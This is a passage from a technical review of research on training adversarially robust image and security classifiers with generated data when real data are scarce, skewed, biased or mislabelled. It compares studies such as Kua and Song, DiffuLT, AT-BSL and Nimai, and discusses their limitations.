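TinyImageNet has 500 training photographs in each of its 200 classes, a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 23.40%, using images from a generator trained on those photographs alone. Images from a generator pretrained on ImageNet raised it by 9.7 points.

About four-fifths of the larger gain seems to come from data outside TinyImageNet. Both generators were EDM models and both classifiers trained for 400 passes, so the main difference was the generators' training data. The second generator was trained on ImageNet, which includes TinyImageNet but has more photographs of the same 200 classes (up to about 1,300 per class) and 800 other classes. Its training data may also have included some of the test photographs.

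Gowal and colleagues had earlier reached 26.66% with a DDPM trained on ImageNet, 3.3 points more than the newer EDM achieved when trained only on TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues' classifier was trained for twice as long, but the additional photographs in ImageNet apparently mattered more than the quality of the generator.

A hospital with 500 scans of each disease can rarely use a larger collection of the same kind of scan. It could hope for a gain closer to the 1.8 points, and even that came from a set of 100,000 photographs, which is large by the standards of medicine or security.

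### When adversarial training does harm

With very few examples, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, whatever data it uses. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed this for what they call directed attacks, which are visible changes that remove information about an object without turning it into something else. They used Waterbirds, photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training against this attack gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one when there were more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training did harm with 20 images and helped with 50. Subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern when the attacker could black out a 2-by-2-pixel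 square.

To explain the harm, Clarysse and colleagues split the robust error into two parts:

robust error ≤ ordinary error + susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of test images on which the attack can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. An image can count towards both susceptibility and ordinary error, so their sum is only an upper limit on the error under attack. TRADES uses an exact split because its boundary error excludes images that the classifier already gets wrong. With 20 Waterbirds images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly but raised ordinary error by much more.

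The same thing happens in a linear model simple enough to calculate. Each input has *d* numbers. The first is *r*/2 for one class and −*r*/2 for the other, and the rest are noise with variance 1. The attacker can change only the first number, by up to ε. When there are far fewer examples than numbers, the noise alone is enough to tell the training examples apart. Adversarial training moves the two classes closer together along the first number, so the classifier relies less on that number and more on the noise. With *n* training examples, the robust error is roughly

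$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 10,000, *n* = 20, *r* = 12 and an attack of 4.5, this works out as follows:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 5% | 34% |
| Susceptibility | 34% | 22% |
| Robust error | 34% | 46% |

The result depends on the attack changing only the informative number. An ℓ∞ attacker would also exploit the weights on the noise, so adversarial training would reduce those weights too. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover that case, since the experiments used only lighting, blur and masks.

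Some standard advice failed in these experiments. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training lowered robust accuracy, and early stopping did not remove the harm. Clarysse and colleagues didn't try generated data, so it is unknown whether it would lower the 200-image threshold. The generated data would have to reduce the ordinary error, which caused most of the damage.

There is some evidence that how much adversarial training reduces performance on medical images depends on the amount of data. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) tested it on chest X-rays, knee scans and lung scans, again without generated data. The adversarially trained models came closer to standard models in performance when data were plentiful.

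### Retraining the generator on less data

A smaller training set also gives the generator less to learn from. Kua and Song measured the combined effect by retraining each generator on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the real images. They used a variational autoencoder, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and flow matching, which turns noise into images along simpler paths than a diffusion model does. None of the generators had been trained on outside data. The classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2) and two vision transformers (ViT and Swin-T), all trained from scratch.

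The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and two medical sets, DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST. The synthetic ratio ranged from 0.2 to 8 with all the real data and was 1 with smaller fractions.

Each experiment compared training on generated images with a method that needs less computation, training on the same number of real images, each altered once by random distortions, shifts or flips. Training was equally long in both cases. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using VP-SDE, which was the best generator on both datasets when only 20% of the data remained (900 images per class in CIFAR-10 and fewer than 100 in CIFAR-100).

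| Dataset and classifier | 20% of the data, nothing added | Gain from generated images | Gain from altered copies | Gain from generated images, all data | Gain from altered copies, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | +2.1 | +3.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 69.7% | +5.2 | +2.7 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 68.6% | +7.1 | +2.8 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0% | +10.0 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +3.3 |
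| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 51.1% | +4.3 | +4.5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 36.6% | +3.2 | +0.8 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 28.8% | +8.2 | +3.0 | +5.8 | +2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 24.6% | +2.4 | +0.1 | +9.5 | +4.6 |

When data were scarce, generated images helped every classifier more on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they helped two classifiers more and two less. A generator trained on fewer than 100 examples per class is probably near the point where its errors cancel the benefit. The lower bound on the distance between VP-SDE's images and the real ones, which is used in Kua and Song's theoretical bound, rose from 0.08 with all of CIFAR-100 to 0.31 with a fifth of it.

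The other two benchmarks left little room for improvement. With 20% of MNIST, images from every generator lowered the accuracy of all four classifiers, by at most 0.6 points, while altered copies raised it for all four. On Fashion-MNIST, neither kind of added image raised accuracy by more than about 1.3 points.

Kua and Song conclude that altered copies achieve most of the largest gains from generated images, which came from adding many images to the full datasets. For example, adding eight VP-SDE images per real one raised ConvNeXt-V2 from 41.92% to 66.41% on CIFAR-100. But the number of passes was fixed, so that classifier also trained for nine times as many steps, and classifiers trained on altered copies got the same extra training. The conclusion is less consistent with the results from 20% of the data, where generated images beat altered copies for three of the four classifiers on both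 CIFAR datasets, often by a factor of two or more.

Results on the medical datasets were mixed when all the real data were used. DermaMNIST has 6,306 training images of skin lesions. Adding eight VP-SDE images per real image raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.35% to 82.83% but lowered that of the other three classifiers by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Adding altered copies of the real images raised the accuracy of all four by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both results are harder to interpret because the added images were spread equally over classes of very unequal size. On BloodMNIST, which has 10,763 training images of blood cells, adding flow-matching images at the same ratio raised the accuracy of ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2 by 0.5 to 1.2 points, from a starting level of about 97% or 98%.

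Kua and Song trained every generator for the same number of passes over its images, so a generator with 20% of the images got only a fifth of the training. This probably makes generators look worse on small datasets, though more training might have either improved them or led them to memorise the images. Kua and Song also trained each generator only once per dataset and fraction, so they can't tell a bad generator from an unlucky run.

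### How much is just longer training?

*GenFormer* (Oehri, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) tested subsets as small as 5% of TinyImageNet, or 25 photographs per class. The researchers retrained EDM on each subset and added 100,000 generated images. Two vision transformers trained on 5% of the photographs plus generated images were more accurate than the same transformers trained on 10% without them. The same was true of 10% with generated images compared with 20% without. The generated images also improved accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and on changes of style, such as paintings of the same objects. The researchers did not test adversarial attacks.

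The gains were even larger on BreastMNIST, a set of 780 breast ultrasound images. Adding 50,000 generated images cut the error from 17.9% to 8.3% for ResNet-18 and from 23.1% to 9.0% for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The test set has only 156 images, so the ResNet-18 improvement amounts to 15 more correct answers. Because the number of passes over the training data stayed at 300, the classifier also trained for more than 60 times as many steps.

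Oehri and colleagues tested how training length affects error on CIFAR-10. Longer training on photographs alone cut DeiT-Ti's error from 10.5% to 5.5%, and training for about the same number of steps with generated images cut it to 3.3%. Longer training without a generator therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

The balance may be quite different in adversarial training, where longer training can't replace generated data because of robust overfitting. This overfitting should be worse with fewer photographs.

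### Injuries and welds

Outside knowledge helped a lot on TinyImageNet, but the outside photographs showed the same classes. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained generators on pictures unlike those common on the internet. Their dataset has 362 images of simulated injuries on actors and manikins, for a robotic system that sorts casualties after a disaster. Four hours of work with manikins and make-up typically produced only 8 to 16 usable pictures.

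The researchers split the images so that no person appeared in both the training and the validation set. They set five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding or a head wound, and expanded the training data for each to 2,000 images per class. The baseline was AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of a photograph and needs no generator. They scored classifiers by macro-recall, the share of each class that the classifier correctly identifies, averaged over classes.

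No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier, with the changes averaged over the tasks:

| Method | How it makes an image | Average change from AugMix | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | from the features of a real photograph | +6.7 points | 3 of 5 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | by partly redrawing a real photograph | +4.2 | 4 of 5 |
| Img2Img | by partly redrawing a real photograph | +3.8 | 3 of 5 |
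| StyleGAN2 | from scratch | −2.2 | 3 of 5 |
| DreamBooth | from scratch | −2.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Stable Diffusion | from scratch | −4.7 | 1 of 5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 | from a written prompt | −13.7 | 1 of 5 |

Methods that start from a real photograph did better than those that don't. This fits the paper's feature-space measurements, in which images from the first group lay closer to the real ones. But the averages are not robust. IP-Adapter's lead comes almost entirely from one task, head wounds, where it gained 32.6 points. Each validation set has only about 110 images, and the paper's standard errors account for randomness in generation but not for the choice of validation images.

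The generators failed in different ways. StyleGAN2 partly memorised its training set. In one class, 1.28% of its images were closer to a training photograph than any two training photographs were to each other. Stable Diffusion often lost the injury it was supposed to show. Some other methods made convincing but easily classified pictures, with clean wounds, good light and a clear view. For each method except StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 of the best images by hand and gave them to classifiers trained with AugMix. The classifiers' recall on these images was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs.

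To check whether extreme scarcity explained the earlier result, the researchers repeated the test on photographs of robotic welds, with 500 real images per class instead of a few dozen or hundred. AugMix reached 80.46% recall in telling good welds from defective ones, while the five generative methods reached 75.41% to 77.79%. The researchers used standard settings without tuning each generator, so a specialist might have got better results from them.

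### From ordinary to robust accuracy

The studies by Kua and Song and by Zhang and colleagues measured classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, not under attack. Accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) can't exceed accuracy on the same images unaltered, so a classifier that fails on unaltered images fails under attack too. Beyond that, their results reveal little about whether generated data raises or lowers robust accuracy, or by how much. With all of CIFAR-10, DDPM images slightly lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images in Kua and Song's experiments, yet they raised robust accuracy by 6 points in Gowal and colleagues' adversarial training.

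The success of altered copies also may not carry over to adversarial training, where strong alterations have had mixed results. A generator could therefore do worse than AugMix in ordinary training and still be the better choice for adversarial training.

Problems with the generated images themselves are more likely to carry over to adversarial training. If a generator has copied 250 photographs, adversarial training still has only those 250 to learn from, and an image labelled as showing an injury is still mislabelled if the injury has been lost. It is harder to judge whether easy images are a problem, since one theory of certified training holds that generated images help because they are easy.

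A model can also be accurate on clean images but vulnerable to attack. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) used 20 steps of PGD to compare models trained only on synthetic images with models trained on real ones. It measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, to adjust for differences in clean accuracy. The models trained on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable, especially those trained with labels. Most defences mix real and generated images, so this result doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to infer robustness from clean accuracy.

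### Defences tested with attacks

Few published studies, including in medical imaging, vary the amount of real data and measure robust accuracy. The obvious experiment would cut CIFAR-10 to a few hundred images per class, retrain the generator on that subset, run adversarial training with and without the generated images, and test the resulting models with AutoAttack.

*TSynD* (Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this defence on small training sets. It cut six medical datasets to 1% and 10% of their training images and trained ResNet-18 classifiers with the help of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. TSynD changes the code of a real image to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rebuilt image, then trains on that image with the original label. It measures uncertainty as disagreement between versions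 of the classifier with different parts switched off. These images make up half of each batch, and TSynD generates new ones at every step, much as adversarial training generates new attacks.

The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | 1% of images, baseline | 1% of images, TSynD | 10% of images, baseline | 10% of images, TSynD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 34.4% | 53.5% | 68.4% | 83.9% |
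| OrganSMNIST | 13.8% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 51.3% |
| PathMNIST | 28.5% | 43.5% | 21.1% | 47.8% |
| OCTMNIST | 5.3% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 42.8% |
| DermaMNIST | 66.4% | 66.7% | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| BreastMNIST | 65.6% | 71.4% | 7.1% | 28.2% |

Some of these gains are large, and TSynD beat random changes to the code in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other. But the attack was probably weak. Niemeijer and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues for it, which suggests the one-step fast gradient sign method, and they give no perturbation budget. The baseline had no adversarial training, so the table doesn't show whether TSynD would improve on the standard defence. The autoencoder had also trained on the full set of images without their labels. At 1%, that was a hundred times as many images as the classifier trained on, so the experiment tests a shortage of labels more than a shortage of images.

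The results in the last two rows can be misleading. In DermaMNIST, one class makes up 66.9% of the test images. With 1% of the training data, TSynD's accuracy was 66.9% on clean images, 66.9% with random noise and 66.7% under attack, which is about what a classifier would score by always giving the most common diagnosis. Attacks would rarely change such a classifier's output, because it doesn't depend on the image. This may also explain why the BreastMNIST baseline looked far more robust with about five training images than with about fifty. On small, imbalanced datasets, robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score for always guessing the largest class.

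### Skeletons and network traffic

Two other defences were designed for security tasks with little data. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Attack-AAIRS, for a classifier that recognises nine people by their walk from short clips of 13 body joints. The clips are extracted from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Attack-AAIRS first trains a GAN on the real clips. It then adjusts a copy of the GAN so that its clips fool the classifier while staying close to the original GAN's output, and adds these clips to the training data. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it isn't limited to altering the few real clips.

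The researchers tested the classifier before and after this step, in ten rounds that each used different test clips. One version had been trained only on real clips, and the other on an equal mix of real and ordinary generated clips.

| Attack | Gain in accuracy under attack, real clips only | Gain, real and generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 7.1 points | 5.4 points |
| PGD | 8.3 | 6.1 |
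| Momentum version of the fast gradient sign method | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Random noise | 24.0 | 1.0 |

Much of the first version's gain is better recognition in general. Accuracy on unaltered clips also rose, from 66.54% to 71.47%, which could account for 4.9 of the 7 or 8 points. The second version is more persuasive because its accuracy on unaltered clips rose by only half a point, to 72.74%. But the figures look noisy. The measured gains against PGD and the basic iterative method differ by about 5 points, although the basic iterative method is essentially PGD without a random start and both attacks used the same budget and number of steps.

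The attacks seem to have been recomputed against the hardened classifier, so they could use its gradients. This is a fair basic test, since the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no component that masks its gradients. But PGD ran for only ten steps, and its budget of 8/255 let it change each coordinate by about 1.6% of its range. Zalameda and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack or an attack designed for their defence, and they left attacks that use their own GAN to future work. They also didn't compare their defence with standard adversarial training.

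The evidence for the Evasion GAN is weaker. Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues designed it to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers (*Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Low Data Regimes*, 2021). Their three datasets each contain 1,748 to 2,560 botnet connections and 70,000 to 391,000 normal ones. The generator produces only samples of the rare class, botnet traffic. A GAN's discriminator normally learns only to tell real samples from generated ones. Here it also learns to tell botnet traffic from normal traffic, and after training it serves as the detector.

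Randhawa and colleagues report that their detector identified normal and "evasion" samples perfectly, while six conventional classifiers did much worse on the evasion samples. But the evasion samples came from the detector's own generator, which it had trained against throughout. The researchers did not test the detector against an independent attacker, with or without knowledge of how it worked. They also did not check that the generated samples correspond to traffic a working botnet could send, because they treat the realism of the traffic as outside the scope of their work.

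Another test of the design removed up to 99% of the zeros from MNIST, leaving as few as about 60. The detector could still distinguish zeros from ones, which is a very easy task, but the generator produced worse zeros as more real zeros were removed.

### No real images at all

*Out of Thin Air* (2023) covers the extreme case, in which the original training data are unavailable. An existing robust classifier guides a generator in making images, and a new network learns to imitate the classifier's outputs on them. Six methods of this kind reached 21.6% to 27.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. The best result is about half the 54% that the larger WRN-28-10 reaches with 50,000 photographs and no generated data. On CIFAR-100, the six methods reached 6.7% to 17.4%. These scores still depend on real photographs, because the existing classifier was trained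 on them.

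## Experiments with imbalanced or biased training sets

A large training set can still mislead a classifier. Some classes may have far fewer examples than others, or a class may lack whole kinds of example, such as road signs in rain. A background may appear with a label so often that the classifier learns to recognise the background instead of the object. Some labels may be wrong. A generator fitted to the data can copy any of these faults, and some ways of using it make them worse.

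Most of the evidence concerns ordinary accuracy. Only two of the studies below tested their classifiers against adversarial attacks, and both concern imbalanced classes.

### Unequal classes under attack

The usual benchmark for imbalanced classes is CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with a long-tailed training set and a balanced test set. It keeps all 5,000 training photographs of the first class (aeroplanes) and progressively fewer of each later class. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the last class (trucks) has 100 photographs and the whole training set has about 14,000.

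Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, found that clean and robust accuracy both fell as classes became rarer, and that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more for the rare classes than for the common ones. The common classes were more robust than the same classes in networks trained on balanced data. A network trained mostly on aeroplanes is biased towards answering "aeroplane", so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change that answer. The same bias makes it easier to get a photograph of a truck misclassified.

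One remedy changes how training turns the network's scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the score for class *i* and *n*ᵢ is its number of training images. This "balanced softmax" gives common classes an advantage during training. With 5,000 aeroplanes and 100 trucks, aeroplanes get an advantage of ln 50, or about 3.9, so the network has to learn higher scores for trucks to compensate. It keeps producing those higher scores at test time, when the advantage is removed.

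In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this raised clean accuracy from 62.33% to 74.46%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 28.15% to 30.55%. Most of the newly recognised images were apparently so close to the decision boundary that an attack could move them back across it. Repeating the rare photographs more often during training lowered robust accuracy to 24.25%.

Imbalanced data also make it easier to report a false gain in robustness. Rescaling the network's scores according to class size seemed to raise robust accuracy to 39.05% under PGD, but accuracy was 28.23% under AutoAttack. Shrinking the scores makes the wrong classes look about equally likely, so PGD pushes the image towards their average instead of towards the easiest one to reach. Several standard remedies for imbalance change the scores in this way, so a PGD result alone is poor evidence that they work.

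### Adding generated images to a skewed set

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) combines balanced softmax with ordinary PGD adversarial training, a method called AT-BSL. The researchers then trained a diffusion model on the same imbalanced set of photographs, generated 100,000 images per class, and trained the classifier on a mix of 30% real and 70% generated images. The classifier was a ResNet-18, the imbalance ratio was 50 and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

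| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.35% | 25.76% |
| AT-BSL | 68.89% | 31.78% |
| AT-BSL with RandAugment (random alterations) | 70.86% | 34.24% |
| AT-BSL with 1 million generated images | 72.61% | 39.48% |

The generated images added 7.7 points of robust accuracy. Five runs of AT-BSL without them had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Robust accuracy also rose about twice as much as clean accuracy, whereas balanced softmax had mostly improved clean accuracy.

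In the same paper, AT-BSL without generated images reached 73.29% clean and 39.12% robust accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 10, almost the same as the last row of the table. The dataset at that ratio has about 6,400 more photographs than the one used in the table, and its rarest class has 500 instead of 100. So the million generated images helped roughly as much as those 6,400 real ones.

Part of the benefit may come from balancing the classes. When 70% of each batch is generated and divided equally between classes, the largest class makes up about 18% of the batch and the smallest about 7%, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 50. But balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because repeating rare photographs also balances the classes but lowered robust accuracy.

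The variety of alterations seems to matter more. RandAugment picks from 14 kinds, and when Yue and colleagues limited it to a single kind, only changes of contrast improved robust accuracy. Three kinds that each did harm alone raised robust accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24% when added to the other eleven. However, RandAugment slightly lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy with TRADES and a few other methods that lack balanced softmax.

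In the diffusion experiment, the team chose the version of the model with the best FID, 6.92, but they don't say which photographs they used to calculate it. If they used the full, balanced CIFAR-10, they relied on information that someone with only a skewed dataset wouldn't have.

### Equal numbers, unequal variety

The 100,000 generated truck images come from 100 photographs, which is 1,000 images per photograph, compared with 20 for aeroplanes. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, an estimate from 100,000 generated samples would have nearly 50 times the error variance if the generator were fitted to 100 measurements instead of 5,000.

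However, a single diffusion model learns all ten classes, so when it generates a truck, it can also reuse what it has learned about roads, lighting and wheels from photographs of cars.

In *DiffuLT*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much photographs from larger classes contribute when generating images for smaller ones. They used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, with 500 photographs in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They trained diffusion models on all classes with at most 100 photographs, plus a varying share of the photographs from larger classes, then generated images for the smaller classes only.

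| Photographs of larger classes shown to the generator | Accuracy on the smaller classes |
|---|---|
| No generated images used | 25.0% |
| None | 26.0% |
| 20% | 28.6% |
| 60% | 30.6% |
| All | 32.8% |

Of the 7.8-point gain in accuracy without any attack, 6.8 points depended on photographs of other classes. This suggests that a generator can help a class with very few examples because it also draws on the others, and that this help would be missing if every class were rare.

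A generated image of a rare class can look too much like a common one. To filter out such images, Shao and colleagues first generate enough to bring every class up to 500, then check each one with a classifier trained on the original skewed photographs. They discard an image if the classifier gives its intended label a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Even this lenient threshold removed a quarter of the 39,153 generated images. Each remaining image counts for 0.3 of a real photograph in the training loss.

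Accuracy over all classes rose from 38.3% without generated images to 45.6% with them, to 48.4% with the lower weight and to 50.7% with the filter. Part of the last gain may be due to chance, because the filter's threshold was the best of four, and both the strictest and the most lenient gave 49.0%.

The filter only partly makes up for the shortage of variety, because it removes harmful images but can't supply missing ones. The classifier that scores the images was also trained on the same skewed data. An ordinary classifier trained on this set labels only 9.1% of test images correctly in the classes with fewer than 20 photographs, so the filter is least reliable on the images that most need checking. This may be why such a lenient threshold worked best.

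### Which classes stay weak

Generated images can considerably narrow the gap in ordinary accuracy between rare and common classes. DiffuLT raised accuracy from 9.1% to 29.0% in classes with fewer than 20 photographs, and from 65.2% to 68.6% in those with more than 100. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 39.2% in the rarest group of classes and fell from 64.0% to 63.2% in the most common group.

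It is less clear whether generated images also improve robust accuracy on the rare classes. Yue and colleagues report robust accuracy by class for random alterations, which helped nearly every class and the rare ones most. For generated images they report only the average, so the 7.7-point gain could have gone mostly to the rare classes or to the common ones. The clean-accuracy results don't settle this, because with balanced softmax a network recognised many more images without resisting attacks on them.

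A class can also have low robust accuracy for reasons other than its size. Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer had much lower robust accuracy than the other classes even when the network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10. The network's internal features for cats partly overlapped with those for other classes, which makes cats easier to attack. In the skewed set used by Yue and colleagues, cats remained the least robust class, although the set contained over 1,300 photographs of cats and only 100 of trucks.

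A defender who generates the same number of images for each class is therefore not aiming for equal robustness. They could instead generate more images for the classes that fail most often under attack. I would also want to see the lowest class accuracy reported next to the average, since an attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one from the weakest class.

### Missing varieties within a class

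Rare classes are also more likely to lack whole varieties. Suppose 1% of trucks are fire engines. A random sample of 100 truck photographs has a 37% chance of containing none, whereas a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly contain several dozen. If there are none, the generator cannot learn to produce fire engines unless it can use features from another class. If there is one, the generator may copy that photograph or leave fire engines out. The omission would barely change the FID, because one photograph in 14,000 has little effect on the mean and spread.

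Wang and colleagues kept only the most confidently labelled images. This can remove what little variety is left, because an unusual truck is likely to get a low confidence score.

Adversarial training does not make up for the missing fire engines. PGD searches within 8/255 of each training image, and a change that small cannot turn a white lorry into a fire engine. The network therefore learns neither to recognise fire engines nor to resist attacks on images of them. Gowal and colleagues' class-coverage test suggests the same is true of whole classes.

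Security data are likely to have this problem because attackers keep changing their methods. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks*, Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested generators on seven tasks with scarce, skewed or noisy data. The data were tables of features, such as network traffic statistics, instead of images. They measured the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. They left adversarial examples to future work, so none of their results measures robustness to a deliberate attack on the classifier.

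One task in the study was to detect malware that secretly uses household devices to mine cryptocurrency, using data with 38 normal samples for every malicious one. A diffusion model called TabDDPM generated no malicious samples, the worst omission in the study. The classifier trained on its output labelled every sample as normal, and the F-score fell by 38%.

Nimai, the team's own generator, raised the F-score on the same task by 17.4%. Nimai turns a real sample into a short list of codes, blanks out some of them and fills in plausible replacements, so each new sample stays close to a real one. SMOTE, a much older method that interpolates between neighbouring samples, raised the F-score by 14.2%.

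Another task used malware that changed over time. The classifier learned five malware families from one month's samples and was then tested on samples from the next twelve months. Its F-score was only 36.4% in the fifth month and 33.6% in the sixth. Adding training samples from a version of Nimai that draws from a whole class raised these scores to 58.0% and 43.1%, although the generator had seen only the first month's data.

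That is a surprisingly large gain for a generator with no information about the later malware. Kanchi and colleagues suggest that drawing from the whole class reaches regions that the original samples miss. Smoother decision boundaries could also explain the gain. In four of the twelve months, none of the methods helped.

The team labelled at most 64 newer samples and had Nimai generate variations of them, which further raised the F-score in the sixth month, the worst, to 53.9%. Retraining on the new samples without generated variations gave 33.4%. There was no clear additional benefit in the fifth month, and none in the other ten. The figures for months five and six are probably a little optimistic, because they are the best among several choices of which earlier month to take the new samples from.

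### Misleading correlations and generator artefacts

Suppose that 95 of every 100 photographs of waterbirds show water in the background. A faithful generator will keep that proportion, and filtering the generated images can increase it. If the filtering classifier relies partly on the background, it might keep 90% of the generated waterbirds on water but only 30% of those on land. The share on water then rises from 95% to 98%.

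Adversarial training may not break the link between background and label. A perturbation of 8/255 is too small to turn a lake into a forest, so the background stays a reliable clue under attack, but it may be large enough to erase fine details of plumage. In the linear model of Xing and colleagues, robust training makes the classifier rely less on directions in which the inputs barely vary. If plumage is such a direction and the background isn't, robust training would make the classifier rely relatively more on the background. This extrapolates from a linear model, and measuring the effect would require adversarial training on data with a known misleading correlation.

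A generator can help if it changes the background while leaving the object alone. ALIA, an earlier method, edits real photographs this way with a pretrained generator that follows written prompts. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, added a record of which pixels the generator had changed. They compare each edited photograph with the original and build a mask *M* that is 1 where the pixels stayed similar and 0 where they changed. The classifier then trains with an extra penalty:

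$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\big\lVert(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*f*_y(*x*) measures how strongly the score for the correct class responds to each pixel, ⊙ multiplies it by the mask pixel by pixel, and α is the weight of the penalty. The penalty counts only the changed pixels, so it discourages sensitivity to the new background, and the classifier learns to rely on the bird.

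On Waterbirds, where the background is strongly linked to the type of bird, ordinary accuracy was 62.2% without editing, 71.4% with ALIA, and 80.7% with both ALIA and the penalty. On two other sets of animal photographs, the penalty added less than 1 percentage point.

The penalty's effect depends on where it is applied. In a related task, finding the bird in ordinary photographs, a network trained with CutMix had an accuracy of 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with it. Penalising random pixels lowered accuracy to 60.5%, and penalising the whole image lowered it to 61.1%.

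The penalty might also make the classifier less vulnerable to attack. With a small perturbation, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by roughly the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients, so if the classifier has no gradient in the background, the attacker can exploit only the bird's pixels. But small gradients at the training images don't guarantee resistance to larger or better-planned changes, and Nagano and colleagues did not test their classifiers with attacks.

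Generated images can also introduce a misleading correlation between an image's class and whether it is generated. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, a real photograph is 50 times as likely to show an aeroplane as a truck, while a generated image is equally likely to show either. As a result, about 97% of the trucks in training are generated, compared with about 40% of the aeroplanes. The contrast is sharper in DiffuLT, where the smallest class has 5 photographs and up to 495 generated images, and the largest has only photographs.

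A network could therefore learn that traces left by the generator indicate a rare class. Real test photographs of rare classes lack those traces, so the network would be more likely to mistake them for common classes. Sehwag and colleagues found that a small network could tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, so the traces are detectable. The overall gains show that any such effect didn't cancel the benefit, but neither paper tests for it. Balancing the real photographs as well would stop the traces from indicating class, but it would mean repeating the few photographs of rare classes much more often.

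### Wrong labels

If a fifth of the photographs labelled "cat" show dogs, a faithful class-conditional generator will produce dogs in about a fifth of its "cat" images. If it generates 100,000 of these images, about 20,000 will show mislabelled dogs, all slightly different. A network can memorise a few mislabelled photographs as exceptions, but it can learn a large and varied set of them as a pattern. Labelling the generated images with a classifier doesn't solve the problem if the classifier learned from the same wrong labels.

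Adversarial training may make each wrong label more harmful. PGD raises the loss for the image's given label, so if a dog is labelled "cat", it makes the image look less like a cat to the network. The training step then teaches the network to answer "cat" for this altered image. Unlike ordinary training, which teaches the wrong answer at the original image, this teaches it at the hardest point nearby, so the error tends to spread over the whole neighbourhood. Gowal and colleagues lost roughly half the benefit of generated images when they used a weak labeller.

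In the Gaussian model of Carmon and colleagues, wrong labels weaken the signal without changing its direction, because the two classes are symmetric. When one class is mislabelled more often than the other, the errors also shift the boundary between the classes.

Kanchi and colleagues tested one-sided label errors on a task with only 180 training samples, 17 of them from networks that repeatedly hijack internet traffic routes. With the original labels, samples generated by Nimai raised the F-score by 32.6%, from 60.5% to about 80%, and samples from a GAN raised it by 14.8%. When the team relabelled 20% of one class as the other, samples from the same two generators lowered the F-score by up to 37%.

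The effect could be so large because the classes are so unequal. If the altered class was the 163 normal networks, about 33 of them were labelled as hijackers, alongside the 17 real ones. A generator would then have learned what a hijacker looks like mainly from normal networks.

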